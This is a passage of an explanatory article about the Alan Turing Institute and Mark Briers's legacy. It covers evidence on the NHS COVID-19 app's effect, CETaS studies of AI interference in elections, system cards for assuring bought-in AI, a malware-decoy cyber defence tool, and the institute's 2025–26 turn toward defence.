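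The second method compared case numbers between areas. People in areas where many installed the app may also have been more cautious in other ways, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of that caution to the app. The researchers therefore matched neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch, and tested whether the area with more users had fewer cases afterwards.

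| Method | Cases averted (range) | Deaths averted | Fall in cases per extra point of uptake, first month | The same, after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 | 0.33% | 0.93% |
| Matched neighbours | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 | 1.09% | 2.86% |

The estimates differ by a factor of two, and Briers used the higher one when he presented the work in March 2021. In the abstract of his talk, *Optimizing and understanding the impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Briers, 2021), he credits the app with preventing about 600,000 cases. His slides give a 95% confidence interval of 320,000 to 920,000, but that interval covers only the uncertainty within the matching method, and the model's central estimate lies below it.

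Neither method is a randomised trial, and matching can't remove every difference between neighbouring areas, such as how many people can work from home. The best evidence that the app itself made a difference is that its effect jumped after the upgrade that corrected the threshold. By both methods, the effect in the first month was little more than a third of what it became after the upgrade. General caution among app users wouldn't explain a jump at that point. The upgrade also improved the distance estimates, so the increase can't all be attributed to the threshold, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the mistake had reduced the app's effect.

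Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the modelling to the app's first year. Their central estimates are that the app averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths, assuming people moderately reduced their risky contacts after an alert. The range around these figures depends on the size of that reduction. Briers did not co-write the paper.

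Despite these benefits, if 6% of alerted people were infected, about 94% of those told to stay at home were not. Fraser thinks quarantine stopped being proportionate in the spring of 2021 and that daily tests should have replaced it. The government kept the policy until August, and so many people got alerts that summer that the press called it a "pingdemic". Fraser says the app was working as designed and sent many alerts because people were having a lot of contact while infections were high.

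### Seven million contacts

*Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023), which Briers co-authored, answered the open question of whether a higher score meant a higher chance of infection. The researchers grouped people who had received alerts according to their exposure, counted how many in each group later reported a positive test, and subtracted the number expected from the general level of infection. The probability of transmission rose almost linearly with the score.

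That evidence from real infections strongly supports the formula. It doesn't cover the period of the error, because the exposure data became fully available only in April 2021. The app also sent no exposure data for people whose scores never reached the threshold, so the evidence can't show how many infections the app missed.

The data also showed a weakness in the rule of 15 minutes at two metres, because time mattered more than distance. Kendall, looking back in March 2026, gives a median exposure of 0.7 hours for all contacts and six hours for those that led to transmission. Household contacts made up about 6% of all contacts and 40% of transmissions. Fraser estimates that a protocol based on these findings could have made tracing about 40% more effective, or cut days in quarantine by a similar proportion.

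Thomas House, a statistician at Manchester, had questioned the formula before the launch. In the Science Media Centre's August 2020 *expert reaction to DHSC press release on Test & Trace app*, he traced its estimates of infectiousness through the unreviewed paper by Briers and his co-authors to Chinese data from early February. He concluded that the app was using figures "estimated for a different country and from six months ago". He wanted several independent groups to contribute, as they did on SAGE, the government's scientific advisory committee for emergencies.

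He had a point about the figures. The bell curve in the May paper puts about 54% of transmission before symptoms begin. When Fraser's group reanalysed the timing with more data that September, they got 41%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 50%. The error probably did little harm in the national app, because the app gives the same weight to every day from two days before symptoms begin to three days after.

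House's request for independent groups is harder to answer. Briers, Fraser and staff of Zühlke helped write the seven-million-contact study, so the people who built the app were also assessing it. Fraser argues that only a team working closely with the app's data could make rigorous estimates, and that peer review at leading journals provided the independent scrutiny. But the journals reviewed those studies after the launch, and House was asking for competing analyses while the team could still change the design.

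## Are the Turing's findings on elections, disinformation and military AI assurance his?

The public record doesn't credit these findings to Briers. Most come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre that the Turing launched in June 2022. By then Tim Watson had run the defence programme for five months.

### Who founded CETaS?

There is no public evidence that Briers was a founder of CETaS, though he may have contributed to it. A research centre takes months to plan, so people at the Turing were probably working on CETaS during 2021, when he ran the programme for at least part of the year. It is not clear who proposed the centre or who first paid for it. techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) names only a supporter, Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for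 national security, who called the centre "an innovative approach" that would help the UK remain a leading voice in international security.

Alexander (Sacha) Babuta has a clearer connection to this work. In 2019–20 he led a GCHQ-sponsored project on AI and national security at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta*, he left in February 2021 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. DGI's *Alexander Babuta*, a conference biography, records that he later joined the Turing's defence programme to lead its work on national security and technology policy. By February 2025 he was director of CETaS, according to an announcement about joint research from the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

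None of these sources calls him the first director. The centre published one of its first papers, on the use of publicly available information in intelligence work, jointly with RUSI, but that is only circumstantial evidence that Babuta shaped the centre early on.

The programme Briers had built up supported CETaS's January 2024 report on AI assurance. He can take some credit for there being a programme able to support it, but not for the report's conclusions, which came two years after his successor was appointed.

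### AI interference in elections

Sam Stockwell, a researcher at CETaS, wrote most of the centre's work on elections. In May 2024, weeks before the UK general election, he and his co-authors published a study of AI-enabled influence operations. They looked at 112 national elections and found AI-enabled interference in 19. They found little evidence that AI had stopped any candidate expected to win from doing so.

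The figure of 19 in 112, or 17%, probably understates the share of completed elections that saw interference. According to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), the 112 included elections still to come in 2024, which had had less opportunity for interference. TechInformed, however, described all 112 as having taken place since January 2023. If 40 of the 112 were still to come and none of the 19 was among them, for example, the share would be 19 in 72, or 26%.

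The count also gives a single fake recording the same weight as a sustained campaign and includes only interference that somebody noticed. It is a reasonable guide to how widespread known cases were in early 2024, but a poor one to how much they mattered.

Comparing results with expectations can detect only large effects. Expectations usually come from opinion polls. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts a candidate on 51% in a two-way race. Sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. If a deepfake then lowers her share by 1.5 points, to 49.5%, she loses, and her defeat looks like an ordinary polling error. The study's finding therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one in a close race.

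Later in 2024, Stockwell and five colleagues examined the US presidential election. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a review of their report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes them as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation than in earlier contests. They had found no measurable change to the result of any election they had studied earlier, including those in the UK, the European Union, Taiwan and India.

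### Changing a result and damaging trust

In January 2025 Stockwell submitted *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* to a parliamentary committee reviewing the 2024 UK general election. He reported no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two reasons. Misleading AI content was much less common than ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers. And the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes hardened existing loyalties instead of winning over undecided voters.

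The first reason may not last. Stockwell himself warned that new models were making realistic fakes easier to produce, for domestic users as well as foreign states. The second is more likely to last, but it doesn't make fakes harmless, because a message that persuades only supporters can still get more of them to vote.

Interference changes an election result only if it moves enough votes in the right places to overcome the winner's margin, but it can damage trust even in a landslide. Trust can also suffer without any fake content. During the UK campaign, people accused one candidate of not being real because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, but he received online abuse anyway. A researcher who counted deepfakes or compared the result with the polls would have missed this case.

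Stockwell used the episode to argue that exaggerated talk about AI can feed conspiracy theories. His other British examples did involve AI. Networks linked to the Russian state put xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages aimed at UK voters. UK users made deepfakes of politicians to mock them and derail discussion. Others made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed. Stockwell feared that more such cases would discourage women from standing for election, which would harm democracy even if the deepfakes changed no votes in 2024.

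He also described some benefits. Fact-checkers used AI to decide which political claims to check first, and one candidate campaigned through a chatbot, "AI Steve", which recorded voters' questions and drew up policy proposals with volunteers' help.

CETaS based all of these findings on what journalists and researchers publicly reported about the campaign, so it could have missed material in private messaging groups. The evidence is enough to show that these harms occurred, but not to measure how many voters lost trust or for how long.

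Stockwell's recommendations were mostly legal. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to be labelled as such, but the label needn't disclose digital editing. He wanted Parliament to require a record of how an advert was edited and by whom. He also asked the Ministry of Justice to review whether electoral law written before these tools existed could deter their misuse, and wanted the government to look for gaps in the powers of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission.

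By the end of 2025, some of the risks he had listed as possibilities had become real. In January he had warned that deepfakes might discourage people from voting, for example with false reports of closed polling stations. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reported attempts to manipulate that year's elections by reducing turnout. It also covered financial scams that exploited elections, and data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for a chatbot to absorb and repeat to users.

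Data poisoning resembles the attacks on AI models that Briers and his co-authors warned of in 2021, but their paper was about protecting computer networks, and the analysis of elections is Stockwell's.

### System cards for AI that agencies buy

Assurance means gathering evidence that a system does what it should, within known limits, and showing that evidence to the people who rely on it. This is harder when someone else built the system. CETaS (2024) accepts that UK national security bodies need industry's help with AI, because government lacks the skills and budget to keep up alone. But an agency that outsources development may lose direct oversight of how the supplier designs and trains the system. The supplier knows what data it used and which tests failed, but the agency may be unable to tell the supplier much about how it will use the system.

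CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) proposes a system card to fill this gap. The card is a structured document that tells the agency about the system's properties before deployment, so that the agency can check them against its requirements. The template covers legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. For a tool that finds military vehicles in satellite images, an agency might want answers to questions like these:

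| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Did the supplier have the right to use its training images? |
| Supply chain | Who built the underlying model, and who can change it? |
| Performance | How many vehicles does the tool miss when there is snow? |
| Security | Can an enemy fool it with paint or decoys? |
| Ethics | Who checks a sighting before anyone acts on it? |

The Ministry of Defence has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 AI policy, *JSP 936 Part 1*, lists the preliminary guidance then available to staff, which included a template for a model card but not for a system card. A model card describes a single model, including its purpose, performance and limitations. The ministry's later *AI Practitioner's Handbook* uses both kinds of card. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a lawyer's guide to the handbook, explains that model cards alone don't give enough information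 about risks and context, and that a system card should be the "single source of truth" for system-level risks.

A model card for the NHS COVID-19 app could have correctly reported the risk-scoring algorithm's AUC of 0.85 while the live alert threshold was five times too high. A system card recording the settings in use would have given the team a chance to catch the mistake, if somebody had compared them with the planned settings.

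CETaS published its template before the ministry's handbook came out, so the template could plausibly have influenced the handbook's cards. But Whittaker doesn't trace the cards to CETaS, and the influence is unproven.

A supplier can also leave an embarrassing test off the card, and an agency without technical staff may not notice. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied the market for outside assurance services with Imperial College London in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They found that various factors limit both supply and demand. An agency that can't judge a supplier's answers itself may therefore struggle to find an outside assessor who can.

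### A current project on cyber defence

The Turing's technical work on cyber defence has continued under Briers's successors. London Tech Week says the current team is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on autonomous defence for critical infrastructure. One of the team's tools, *Smoke and Mirrors*, protects the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power grids and water stations.

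Malware aimed at a power grid may do nothing visible on an office laptop, because it acts only when it detects industrial equipment. The tool therefore creates a virtual industrial system realistic enough to trigger it. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), a user uploads a suspicious file, or the tool finds one through background monitoring. Any malware in the file then behaves as it would on a real target. The tool records how the malware tries to manipulate the industrial process and produces a report on what it was probably designed to do. Defenders can use the report to quarantine the file or fix the weakness the malware exploits.

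The method works only while the imitation is convincing, because malware that recognises a fake can stay dormant. The annual report gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't yet judge how often the deception succeeds.

The same team is writing benchmarks, with standard tasks and attack scenarios, for AI agents that would help people defend infrastructure. The benchmarks address a need similar to the one Briers and his co-authors raised in 2021, when they called for better simulated data. Cyber defence is therefore the area where the Turing's current work is closest to his own, though he has no documented role in either project.

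### How defence became the institute's priority

When Briers was director, defence was one programme among many at the Turing. The institute began to narrow its work after an independent review in 2023, and its main public funder required a sharper focus as a condition of its support. According to the annual report, managers reviewed more than 100 projects in 2024–25 and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them.

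In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, demanded that the Turing focus more on defence research. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it didn't. On 15 August the institute's leaders agreed to "step up" their work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They said this was the institute's duty "at this time of national need".

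Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her departure on 4 September. She said that her reorganisation was nearly finished and that it was the right time for new leadership. As well as the defence demand, she had faced staff protests about job cuts and cancelled projects. Kyle lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, but the policy stayed in place.

The government's case rested mainly on money. In *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (Times Higher Education, 2025), a spokesperson for Kyle's former department said the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for ministers to have some input and to expect value for taxpayers. Ministers had also made defence a priority for research spending and economic growth.

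Critics mostly objected to the narrowing of the Turing's focus rather than to defence research itself. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that it could exclude many academics and lead the Turing to lose its standing as the national institute for AI. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, didn't think a defence focus was "inherently problematic", but objected to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He also wanted the Turing to give government "dispassionate advice" on the ethics and regulation of AI.

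The programme that followed in October 2025 was broader than the critics had feared, keeping health and the environment alongside defence. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) describes the main new defence project as a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. The institute also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise its board on supporting the government's aims.

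Sellahewa's worry looked more justified in 2026, when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, found scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also recommends bringing back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which would partly address Clement-Jones's concern about independence.

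That concern applies to AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), a defence research centre the Turing set up in April 2026. AIDA studies how the armed forces can use AI responsibly and effectively, and advises senior defence officials. In a job advertisement for AIDA's deputy lead, The Alan Turing Institute (2026) asks for experience of winning grants from government funders of defence AI policy. The deputy would also mentor researchers "in line with Defence's feedback and requirements". Such close contact should make the research more useful to the ministry, but it also gives researchers a reason to avoid conclusions their main customer won't like. Readers of AIDA's public reports should want to know who commissioned each one and whether the ministry could change it.

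The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, came from the government unit that builds gadgets for the UK's spy agencies. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus. He also argued that the UK needs some AI that no foreign government or company can switch off, after the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*, adds that Williamson doubts claims that AI could wipe out humanity and hasn't seen convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote. Briers is not on record as sharing Williamson's opinions.

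The following month, reviewers found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).
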